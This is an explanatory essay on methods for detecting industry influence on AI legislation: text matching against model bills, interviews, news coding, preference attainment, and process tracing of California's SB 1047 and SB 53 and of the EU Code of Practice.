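| frontier | Left out | 0 |
| developer shall | Two matches | 4 |
| write and | Two gaps | 2 |
| publish a safety framework | Four matches | 10 |

The best alignment starts after "frontier", because pairing that word with "large" would lower the score by one point. Including "developer shall" requires two gaps but still scores higher than matching only the last four words, which would score 8.

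A program finds this alignment by filling in a grid, with the words of one text along the top and those of the other down the side. The score for word *i* of one text and word *j* of the other is

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max{0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − 1},

where *s* is 2 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The zero lets an alignment begin anywhere, so the program can find a borrowed paragraph inside a very long bill. The highest number in the grid is the final score.

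Neither method takes account of meaning, as two more comparisons with the model bill show.

| Wording in a state bill | Trigram Jaccard score | Smith–Waterman score |
|---|---|---|
| frontier developer shall write and publish a safety framework | 0.20 | 10 |
| large developer need not publish a safety framework | 0.22 | 10 |
| major AI company must disclose its plan for managing risk | 0 | 0 |

A bill that frees developers from the duty scores at least as high as one that imposes it, while a fair paraphrase scores nothing.

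Researchers use sentence embeddings to catch paraphrases. A language model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two lists, **u** and **v**, by their cosine, **u**·**v** / (|**u**||**v**|). For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and for identical lists it is 1. Two sentences that differ only by a "not" can still score high.

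Kim and colleagues tested how much language models help detect borrowed text. Annotators sorted 4,721 pairs of subsections from the Congress of 2009–10 into five classes, from unrelated to identical. The researchers trained several language models on 3,305 of these pairs and tested them on 944 others. On a measure that gives each class equal weight, RoBERTa scored 76.8 out of 100, while a classifier using Smith–Waterman scores got 37.7.

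The older method, Smith–Waterman, does much better if a researcher only needs to rank pairs by similarity. When Kim and colleagues compared whole sections of bills related to the 2010 health care law, its correlation with human judgements was 0.57, compared with 0.58 for RoBERTa. Even the best version of RoBERTa, trained on extra artificial examples, scored only 51.9 on pairs that shared only one or two policy ideas. Negotiation tends to produce this kind of partial borrowing, so it is probably common in bills that companies have influenced.

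### Copied bills in the states

Matthew Burgess and colleagues built the Legislative Influence Detector to compare more than 500,000 state bills with one another and with 2,400 model texts from lobbying groups. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector* explains that running the Smith–Waterman algorithm on every pair could take thousands of years. The system therefore uses a quick search to pick the 100 most similar documents for each bill and runs Smith–Waterman only on those.

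The method's developers found that matches were reliable only above a score of 100, which requires more than 50 matching words. A single sentence barring an agency from setting standards would score far below that, even though it could affect AI companies more than the rest of a bill.

Linder and colleagues applied a similar method to about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015. Of about 225 million pairs of bills, about 1.3 million, or 0.6 percent, scored above 100. To check the scores, they used about 490,000 pairs from the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of bills on the same policy. High-scoring pairs were usually on the same list, but most pairs on the same list had low scores. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar policies, but a low score is poor evidence that they don't. Some of the low scores are to be expected, since two legislatures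 may write their own bills on the same subject.

In 2019, *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity published the results of a two-year investigation of nearly a million bills. According to the Center, a dozen reporters first collected more than 2,100 model bills by searching websites and interviewing lobbyists and lawmakers. A computer program then compared a bill with a model only if they had a keyword in common, and scored the pair only if they also shared a string of six words. Scores ran up to 100 and depended on the longest shared string and the number of shorter ones.

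The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more. They found at least 10,000 since 2010, about 1 percent of all the bills they searched, and more than 2,100 of these became law. They estimated that another 10,000 with lower scores were probably copies, so their strict cutoff may have missed half of the bills copied from the model bills they had.

More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. One of ALEC's model bills, the Asbestos Transparency Act, reached at least 32 states and became law in 12. It makes people with an asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company, which can take months longer than many of them will live. The Colorado senator who introduced it told the Center for Public Integrity and its partners that he had not known one of his expert witnesses worked for the US Chamber of Commerce.

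The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 did not know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, had put his name to 72 such bills, mostly on the strength of short memos from colleagues. These interviews are more relevant to the range of options than the number of matches is, because a legislator who doesn't know that an interested group wrote a bill has less reason to ask what the group left out.

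Many of the groups that wrote the copied bills wanted opposite things, though the investigation describes the bills as "the nation's largest, unreported special-interest campaign". Murt was the main sponsor of only one model bill, a workplace smoking ban from the State Innovation Exchange, a liberal counterpart to ALEC. Other model bills increased penalties for human trafficking or made it easier for members of the armed forces to vote.

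The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez had already studied ALEC's part in this. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, his paper with Kashin, compared nearly 1,000 leaked proposals with state legislation from 1995 to 2013. He found that less experienced lawmakers were more likely to use copied bills. In the 2019 investigation, he said that many of them know they are pro-business but not what that means for particular bills.

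This supports Hall and Deardorff's idea that lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them. Hertel-Fernandez also attributes ALEC's success to its yearly conferences and its lasting relationships with new legislators. He thinks progressive groups have done worse because they invested less in such relationships. If he is right, text matching captures only part of what ALEC provides.

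Searches for copies of model bills usually depend on a library of known models. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, by Burgess, Giraudy and Adar, instead describes LobbyBack, a system that groups bills that share text and reconstructs the version they might have come from. The researchers then compared the groups with more than 1,800 known models and found matches for 360, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The Center for Public Integrity built a separate tool that found common language in about 60,000 bills. The Online News Association credits that tool with flagging previously unknown models. Either approach could reveal a company's private draft, but only after more than one legislator had used it.

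### Model bills on AI

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University have applied text matching to AI bills. Their study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 with three model bills. One reportedly came from Workday, a human resources software company. The others were the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and ALEC's model AI act.

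The researchers split each text into sentences and ignored those shorter than ten words. They scored each pair of sentences by the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences matched sentences in the bill by 80 percent or more.

| Model | Bills from 2023 | Bills from 2024 | Bills from 2025, to mid-April | Where |
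|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress and four states |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Six states |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4 percent, closely resembled any of the three model texts, and the civil rights group's text accounted for the most matches. The federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 follows that text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its part on data security. Comparing texts can show that a bill omits an option found in its model, but not why. The ACLU had endorsed the federal bill, so it was not a neutral observer of which texts were spreading.

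The choice of cutoff affects results as small as these. In 2024 the news site The Record found six state bills that resembled Workday's model legislation. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of them, but Connecticut's SB 2 fell below their cutoff. They also found an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not listed.

Pham and colleagues also left out about 89 bills with words such as "budget" or "appropriation" in their titles, because such bills cover too many subjects. A study of banking law with the same rule would have missed Citigroup's exemption, which became law in a spending bill. The researchers also shortened bills of more than 5,000 words, keeping only the passages around AI keywords, on average 23 percent of the text. Both choices make the comparison more manageable, but they exclude some of the places where a company's clause would be least noticeable.

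None of the three models came from a frontier developer, so the study can't show whether wording from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has spread. Testing that would require their drafts, which rarely become public. Anthropic's leaked bill is an exception, and researchers could search later bills for its more distinctive clauses.

### School guidance and TeachAI

The clearest case of near-verbatim copying in AI policy is in state guidance for schools. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Such guidance isn't legally binding, but schools often follow it. Wyoming's guidance reproduces a template from TeachAI, a non-profit initiative, word for word, while Utah's and West Virginia's adapt it. TeachAI is named or linked in 28 of the 36 documents, so states generally aren't hiding the connection.

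The researchers found 6,239 ten-word phrases that appeared in more than one document. These phrases overlap, so a single copied passage adds many to the count. A copied passage of 100 words contains 91 ten-word phrases, so about 70 such passages would produce the whole total. Using sentence embeddings, the researchers also found 88 shared sentences with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, which they treat as verbatim.

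Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science in schools, helped launch TeachAI and co-wrote its toolkit. Memon and colleagues cite *Coding Kids*, a book by the journalist Natasha Singer on how large technology companies and groups they fund, including Code.org, have influenced what children learn. Technology companies are therefore indirectly linked to TeachAI, but this doesn't show that any of them wrote or paid for the text that Wyoming copied. Memon and colleagues suggest that states may rely on such groups less because of corporate influence than because agencies lack the time or expertise to do the work themselves.

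A template can also spread a way of framing policy. Eighty-six percent of the documents mention preparing students for work, and many describe it as urgent. Memon and colleagues warn that such language can make using AI in schools look inevitable. If a department starts from a text about how to introduce AI, its staff may never consider waiting for better evidence. No state named parents among the people who prepared its guidance, and only five named students, so few of the people most likely to ask about waiting were involved.

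The topics states covered had almost no relationship to their wealth, politics or student populations. Common sources would help explain this, but so would common circumstances, such as the federal privacy law that applies to schools in every state. Privacy is discussed in 97 percent of the documents. With only 36 documents, the tests could also have missed moderate differences between states.

### Who copied whom

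Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee's model date from 2023, although the group released its text only in December of that year. The group may have borrowed from those bills, circulated its draft early or used the same older source. Legislators could also have added the wording later, since Pham and colleagues compared only the latest version of each bill. Three bills from 2023 also match Workday's model, which The Record made public in March 2024. The researchers say they cannot explain this, and that some of these bills may have influenced the model.

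State frontier laws contain a lot of text with a common source. A program would find long matches between the laws of New York and California, for example, because New York's amendment aligned its law with California's. To trace one company's draft, a researcher would first have to remove all the text it shared with earlier laws, then look for the draft's unusual wording in bills that appeared after the company began circulating the draft.

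Some documents include the source of their text. Wisconsin's school guidance presents some material as "borrowed from" Washington State. Memon and colleagues found 61 cases of one state citing another's work, but the citing state said it had adopted something specific in only eight of them.

More often, somebody has to investigate. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* recommends looking up a bill's sponsors, checking who donated to them and calling the lawmakers and lobbyists involved. The 2019 investigation obtained an email in which the office of Robin Vos, Speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, asked the legislature's lawyers to draft an attached document "as stated". The attachment was a model bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank. Text matching had found the same model in 13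 states, but only the email showed how it entered Wisconsin's legislature.

Even a proven copy does not show that options narrowed. If 13 legislatures introduce the same bill, they consider one version of a policy instead of the several they might have written. But some might otherwise have considered no bill on the subject, and for them the copy adds an option. Finding out which happened means looking at what else each legislature was considering at the time.

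### False alarms and rewritten bills

Suppose 40 of 1,800 AI bills are copies of a company's model bill. A program that detects 90 percent of copies will find 36 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 1,760 bills, it will produce about 35 false alarms, so nearly half of the 71 bills it flags will not be copies. There are so many false alarms because original bills outnumber copies 44 to 1.

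A person could read all 71 bills in a few days and remove the mistakes. That becomes impractical when researchers compare every bill with every other, because 1,800 bills make about 1.6 million pairs. Even if the program wrongly flagged only one pair in a thousand, it would produce about 1,600 false matches. Researchers can raise the cutoff, as the journalists did in 2019, but they then miss more real copies.

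Rewriting to avoid detection is a growing problem. Data Science for Social Good conceded that its detector missed bills rewritten to avoid it, but argued that it would at least force lobbyists to rewrite the text every time. That took substantial effort in 2015, when a person had to do it. A lobbyist can now ask a chatbot for a different version for each state and have them all within minutes. Embeddings may still catch some of these, but Kim and colleagues tested their models on the ordinary changes that congressional drafters make, which are probably easier to detect than a deliberate attempt to hide the source.

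A fall in the number of matches is hard to interpret. The number of bills resembling Workday's model bill fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, and Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have discouraged copying. The same publicity would have given anyone still using the model bill a reason to reword it. Chatbots could also create false matches, if legislative staff in two states asked the same one for a bill on safety frameworks and received similar text.

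Text matching also requires two texts to compare, so it cannot detect when a legislator gave up on licensing before anyone drafted a clause. A thousand bills could share no wording with any company's draft and still all leave out the same option.

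## Detecting options that were dropped or never raised

To find out why an option never reached a draft, or dropped out of one, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence: participants' memories, news reports, companies' stated preferences, changes between versions of a bill, and what other places did about the same problem. Each kind of evidence can lead to a different mistake.

### Asking people who were there

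An interview study needs access to people who took part in a decision or watched it closely. The researcher asks them all the same questions and sorts the answers into categories. Interviews can reveal conversations that nobody wrote down, so they offer the best chance of finding an option that was dropped in private. The usual error is to treat what well-informed people believe as a record of what happened.

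Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, before California had passed or vetoed any law on frontier AI. Most of the interviews were with people at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One current and one former congressional staffer took part, but the researchers approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed people a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9.

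Some of the 15 out of 17 interviewees might never have raised agenda-setting if the table had not supplied the term. The sample was also not random, so the figure doesn't measure what share of AI policy experts hold this view. The category was very broad, covering warnings about an arms race with China, company safety frameworks that become the default for regulation, and steering policy discussions into technical detail. The former staffer compared this last tactic to debating the military using the military's own statistics.

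Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. They also disagreed about what regulation was for. Together they named 14 goals, but only preventing harm came up in most interviews. One expert might think an option had been suppressed when another would have left it out on its merits.

The study is therefore good evidence that people close to AI policy saw companies trying to set the agenda. To find out whether the companies succeeded, a researcher would have to ask about particular options. Before mentioning companies, the researcher could ask legislative staff to list every measure they were discussing on a given date, and then ask what became of each one. If a sponsor's aide and a lobbyist, interviewed separately, both remembered a licensing clause disappearing after the same meeting, that would be stronger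 evidence than 15 general impressions.

### Counting news reports

Press coverage is much easier to obtain than interviews. Researchers write a list of tactics, collect articles, have at least two people mark the tactics in each article, settle disagreements and count the results. This method can lead them to mistake how often a tactic is reported for how often it is used.

Birhane and colleagues used this method to find their 249 instances of 27 mechanisms in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles from a private forum where researchers shared news about AI regulation. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

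Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum's articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 percent, respectively. The forum's figures are probably higher because people who follow corporate influence share articles that report it. A study based only on the forum would have made lobbying look about thirteen times as common as one based only on Reuters.

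The readers also found the mechanisms hard to recognise. Before they compared notes, the two people assigned to each article had picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They then agreed on the final labels through discussion. That is reasonable for difficult material, but another team could read the same 100 articles and arrive at a number quite different from 249.

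The list of 249 includes breaking existing privacy or copyright law and exaggerating what a technology can do, so the figure is not a count of the times a company kept a policy option from being considered.

A reliable news report can establish that a meeting or a threat took place, and when. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that companies were using more tactics or that reporters had become more interested in them. Press coverage is close to useless for detecting options that nobody raised, because reporters don't cover a hearing that a committee never considered holding.

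### Scoring who got what they wanted

Preference attainment compares what an actor asked for with what it got. The researcher must place the actor's stated position, the initial policy and the final policy on the same scale. If the actor asked for *p*, the bill started at *s* and the law ended at *f*, the actor's gain is |*s* − *p*| − |*f* − *p*|.

A bill can move toward a developer's position without the developer having influenced it. Suppose a bill starts at 8 on a 0-to-10 scale of strictness and becomes law at 4, and a developer had asked for 3. The gap between the bill and the developer's request has shrunk from 5 to 1, so the developer seems to have won four-fifths of what it wanted. But if the governor had wanted 4 all along and would have vetoed anything else, the law would have ended up at 4 even if the developer had asked for nothing.

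The table compares this case with two others. The developer wants 3 in each of them.

| What happened | First draft | Final law | Law without the developer | Apparent gain | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer persuaded legislators | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Governor insisted on 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sponsor expected a fight and wrote a weak bill | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Preference attainment cannot distinguish the first two cases. In the third, where the strict option was never written down because of an anticipated reaction, it attributes no influence to the developer. The "law without the developer" column would resolve both problems, but the method provides no way to fill it in.

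Stated positions can mislead too. A company that expects to compromise may ask for 1 when it would be happy with 3. How much a group seems to have won also depends heavily on the date of the statement. The joint letter that three trade associations sent about SB 53 in September 2025 listed only what they still disliked after the latest amendments. The associations got almost nothing if judged by that letter, but they did rather well compared with the July version of the bill, which had a maximum penalty ten times as high.

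### Earlier drafts and other places

To compare drafts, a researcher collects every dated version of a bill, lines up the clauses, and marks each one as added, strengthened, weakened or dropped. For each change, the researcher then looks for letters, hearings and meetings dated between the two versions. The result depends heavily on which draft the comparison starts from.

For example, SB 53's text of 8 July 2025 did not require audits. According to *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025), the Assembly's privacy committee proposed adding them at its hearing that month. The requirement had been removed by 5 September. A researcher who starts from the 8 July text will therefore see no change on audits and miss that legislators dropped the requirement in the committee's version within eight weeks.

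A researcher can compare jurisdictions, as Crenson did with two steel towns, by listing the options each one considered and checking how the jurisdictions differ besides their exposure to the industry. This method goes wrong most often when policymakers in each jurisdiction are watching what the others do, because the jurisdictions are then no longer separate cases.

California and New York show how easily this can happen. By September 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, while California's bill allowed at most $1 million. Many of the same companies had an interest in both bills, so their presence alone cannot explain the gap. A more promising explanation is that California's legislators had seen their governor veto a frontier AI bill the year before, and New York's had not. But New York's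 governor then insisted on changes, and the amended law cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Comparing the two states in September would have suggested that New York had resisted pressure, but the same comparison six months later would have suggested the opposite.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Process tracing combines these kinds of evidence within a single case. The researcher breaks the case into dated steps, lists the possible explanations for each step, and works out what evidence to expect if each explanation were true. Most evidence only makes an explanation more or less likely, but some can rule one out. If legislators dropped a clause before a company objected to it, the objection did not cause the change, although legislators may have dropped the clause because they expected an objection. Other evidence comes close to proving an explanation, such as an email in which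 a sponsor agrees to delete a clause in return for a company's neutrality.

In July 2024, before California's SB 1047 was vetoed, Anthropic asked Senator Scott Wiener to remove the bill's proposed new regulatory agency and to limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. In August, Wiener replaced the agency with a smaller board inside an existing one, narrowed the power to sue, and said publicly that he had accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. This is the best evidence in this sequence of events that a frontier developer got a provision removed, because the request, the change and the sponsor's explanation all match. After the changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

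Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He mainly objected to the bill's focus on large models regardless of their use. He did not object to audits or heavy penalties, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Wiener then based SB 53 on the report of Newsom's expert group.

The table follows six provisions through three texts. The last column lists any request to remove or weaken a provision found in the two analyses of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection or elsewhere in the public record.

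| Provision | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53 after July 2025 hearing | SB 53, September 2025 | Known request against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No | None by name; Anthropic later criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer discloses whether it has one | No such duty | None by name |
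| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No | No | Critics raised surveillance |
| Outside audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | No | Unnamed opponents, July to September 2025 |
| Power to update who is covered | State board | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice | Unnamed opponents, same period |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, 30 percent for repeats | $10 million | $1 million | Unnamed opponents, same period |

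For a model whose computing cost $500 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first offence and $150 million for a later one. Those penalties were for causing harm or an imminent risk to public safety, whereas SB 53's are for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework.

Over the summer of 2025, legislators also took contractors out of the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a danger has less protection than an employee. The July bill would have made public developers' risk assessments of models they use internally, but legislators changed this to confidential summaries for the state. They also took away the power of cities and counties to regulate frontier models.

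Some changes made the bill stricter, and researchers who looked only for weakened clauses would miss them. The July bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September bill lowered the figure to 50, which brings more risks within the law. Developers with less than $100 million in revenue, whom the July amendments would have left out, also gained a few basic duties.

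### Testing the explanations

The provisions in the table were dropped at two different times, perhaps for different reasons. The bar on release, the compulsory shutdown capability and the checks on cloud customers were gone by July 2025. Newsom had recently vetoed one of Wiener's bills, and an expert report had favoured disclosure. Either would be enough to explain a milder bill. Developers could still have influenced the veto, since much of the industry had campaigned for it, but showing that would require evidence about how Newsom decided.

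The veto message is a poor guide to what SB 53 contained. Wiener kept the computing threshold, and legislators added a revenue test that focused the main duties even more on the biggest companies. Following the message would have meant paying less attention to size and more to how people use AI. The governor's office may have asked for different things in private.

The expert report explains the emphasis on transparency, but it can't explain why the audit requirement was dropped. The committee pointed out that this requirement had matched the experts' emphasis on independent evaluation.

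The timing of the summer cuts is consistent with pressure from opponents, and the committee attributed the cuts to "opposition concerns" without saying whose. But it would be odd if the trade associations had pushed for the higher revenue threshold, because it exempted more smaller developers from the main duties, and the associations had objected to leaving those developers out. Someone else may have wanted the change, or legislators may have decided on their own to spare medium-sized companies.

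The audits may also have been dropped for lack of votes. The committee had passed the version with audits 10–0, but the full Assembly might not have. The Senate's 37–0 vote is not evidence of support for audits, because it came before Wiener added the transparency rules. Legislators may also have thought that audits could wait for another bill, as the committee had delayed them until 2030 because there were so few AI auditors.

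A rough calculation shows how strongly the committee's statement suggests that opponents' pressure caused the audit cut. Suppose that before reading it, a researcher thinks pressure and other causes are equally likely. Suppose also that a committee would use these words in 90 percent of cases where pressure was the cause, and in 30 percent of cases where legislators had other reasons but wanted to sound accommodating. The statement is three times as likely if pressure was the cause, so the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, and the probability of pressure rises from 50 to 75 percent.

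The same words don't help distinguish a frontier developer's influence from a trade association's, because the committee could have written them in either case. The committee's register of opponents lists no frontier developer, although some developers belong to the associations on it. The associations had sent a letter on 12 July, before the hearing at which the committee took up the audit amendment. Letters from the seven weeks after that hearing are worth looking for. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August, within that period, but its known request was for other ways to comply. A letter from a developer asking for the audits to be removed would make a developer's influence considerably more likely.

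### How the European Code changed

The EU's Code of Practice went through three public drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final text appeared that July. All participants could comment in writing and attend meetings, but developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups, on the grounds that they would have to follow the Code. There they could explain why a measure was impractical and hear the drafters' reaction, which most other participants had far fewer chances to do.

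The clearest change was to the treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination, which the early drafts named among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The final Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other risks, taking fundamental rights into account.

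Birhane and colleagues write in passing that the Code "was diluted at each stage" until human rights protections became optional. This fairly describes what happened to discrimination in March, though the final text partly reversed the change. Discrimination is still off the compulsory list, but companies must now consider fundamental rights when they search for further risks. The final Code also kept a requirement for outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

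Developers' access came before these changes, but so did several other things. The European Commission had begun a campaign to simplify its digital rules. Some technical experts thought that discrimination depended more on how a company used a model than on the model, which would be a reason to deal with it elsewhere in the AI Act. In April 2025 the US government wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act pushed in the opposite direction. In March they protested against making the assessment of some risks voluntary, which may help explain why fundamental rights came back.

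A researcher tracing the process would want the notes from the developers' workshops, to see whether and when anyone asked for discrimination to become optional. No public log links the requests made there to changes in the text, so the three drafts are weaker evidence of who was responsible than California's bills are. They are better evidence of what changed, because the chairs explained their choices at each stage.

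### A standard for showing capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars and journalists were far too quick to see capture whenever an industry benefited from regulation. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the industry captured its regulator, although it only shows that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted it. A leaked memo in which an AI company looked forward to a friendly regulator would be weak evidence of capture for the same reason.

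According to Carpenter and Moss, a researcher who wants to show capture must first give an account of the public interest that is specific enough to be proved wrong. The researcher must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, the researcher must show that the industry deliberately pursued this shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Evidence of a motive is not enough, and neither is evidence that the industry benefited, since almost any rule benefits somebody.

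| Requirement | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest baseline | Available: the expert group's report | Available: the AI Act, which counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk |
| Shift away from it, towards industry | Yes on audits; mixed overall | Yes in the March draft; partly reversed in the final text |
| Industry action that caused it | Probable for opponents as a group; not shown for any frontier developer | Access shown; effect not shown |

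Neither case meets the full standard, though SB 53 comes closer because the committee gave a reason for the cuts. The result also depends on the baseline. Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 would show a much larger shift, while someone who thought the experts had recommended too much would find no shift that mattered.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced but not eliminated the benefits of regulation. If industry caused an appreciable part of the audit cut, SB 53 would be a candidate for weak capture, since even its critics mostly prefer it to no law. Carpenter and Moss add that weakening a rule through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than weakening it inside an agency, because voters can punish legislators. This point favours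 SB 53 more than the European Code, which appointed experts wrote.

The standard is very demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead researchers to miss some real cases. They think American airline regulation before 1978 comes closest to meeting it, but even there they call proof of the industry's causal role elusive. A researcher who only wants to know whether developers removed an option can leave out the public interest and look only at the change and its cause. By this lower standard, Anthropic's 2024 request to drop SB 1047's new agency probably qualifies, whether or not the change was good.

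### Better records and what they would cost

Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records. Legislatures already publish successive versions of bills, but often not the proposed amendments that were left out. Publishing those would cost little. The main objection is that officials need room to try out ideas without a public fight over each one, and that they would work out more of them by phone if every rough draft became public. Releasing the drafts a year or two after the final vote would avoid most of this problem, but it would come too late to affect the bill.

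A log of outside text would reveal more. A sponsor's office would record who supplied any wording it received, when, and for which clause. Anthropic's draft bill would have appeared in such a log without a leak. If a legislature handled 2,500 bills a year with ten outside submissions each, and each entry took 15 minutes, the log would require 6,250 hours of work a year, or between three and four full-time jobs. It would also place a less visible burden on small groups that are nervous about legal requirements. Large companies could avoid the log by describing what they wanted in a meeting and leaving the legislator's staff to write the wording.

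Disclosing positions on bills would take even less work, perhaps an hour or two for a company that lobbies on a dozen bills in a quarter. Federal lobbying forms do not require companies to state which side they are on, but Colorado and Iowa already require lobbyists to declare their positions on bills. However, a company that supports a bill while pressing for the removal of its audit clause would truthfully report its support, so the form would need to cover individual clauses. Companies would object that this exposed their negotiating strategy.

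None of these records would contain an option that an official gave up before drafting anything. To capture those options, committees and agencies would have to list the measures they had considered and say why they rejected each one. The European Commission already does something like this in its impact assessments, which describe options that officials discarded early. Such a list takes staff time and gives opponents material for a lawsuit, and officials may be tempted to include weak alternatives to make their preferred choice look good. Still, researchers could compare the dated list with what companies were asking for.

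Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency rules alone would do enough to curb industry influence, and one thought that publishing officials' meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Another said that the most important stage may come before anyone has drafted a proposal, so a log that begins when a bill is introduced would start too late.

An article in ProMarket suggests going further and scoring agencies' decisions against an agreed index of capture. It concedes that no accepted measures exist yet and that few qualified people could apply them without bias. Whoever designed the index would also have to decide what the public interest required, and AI companies would have a strong incentive to take part in that discussion.
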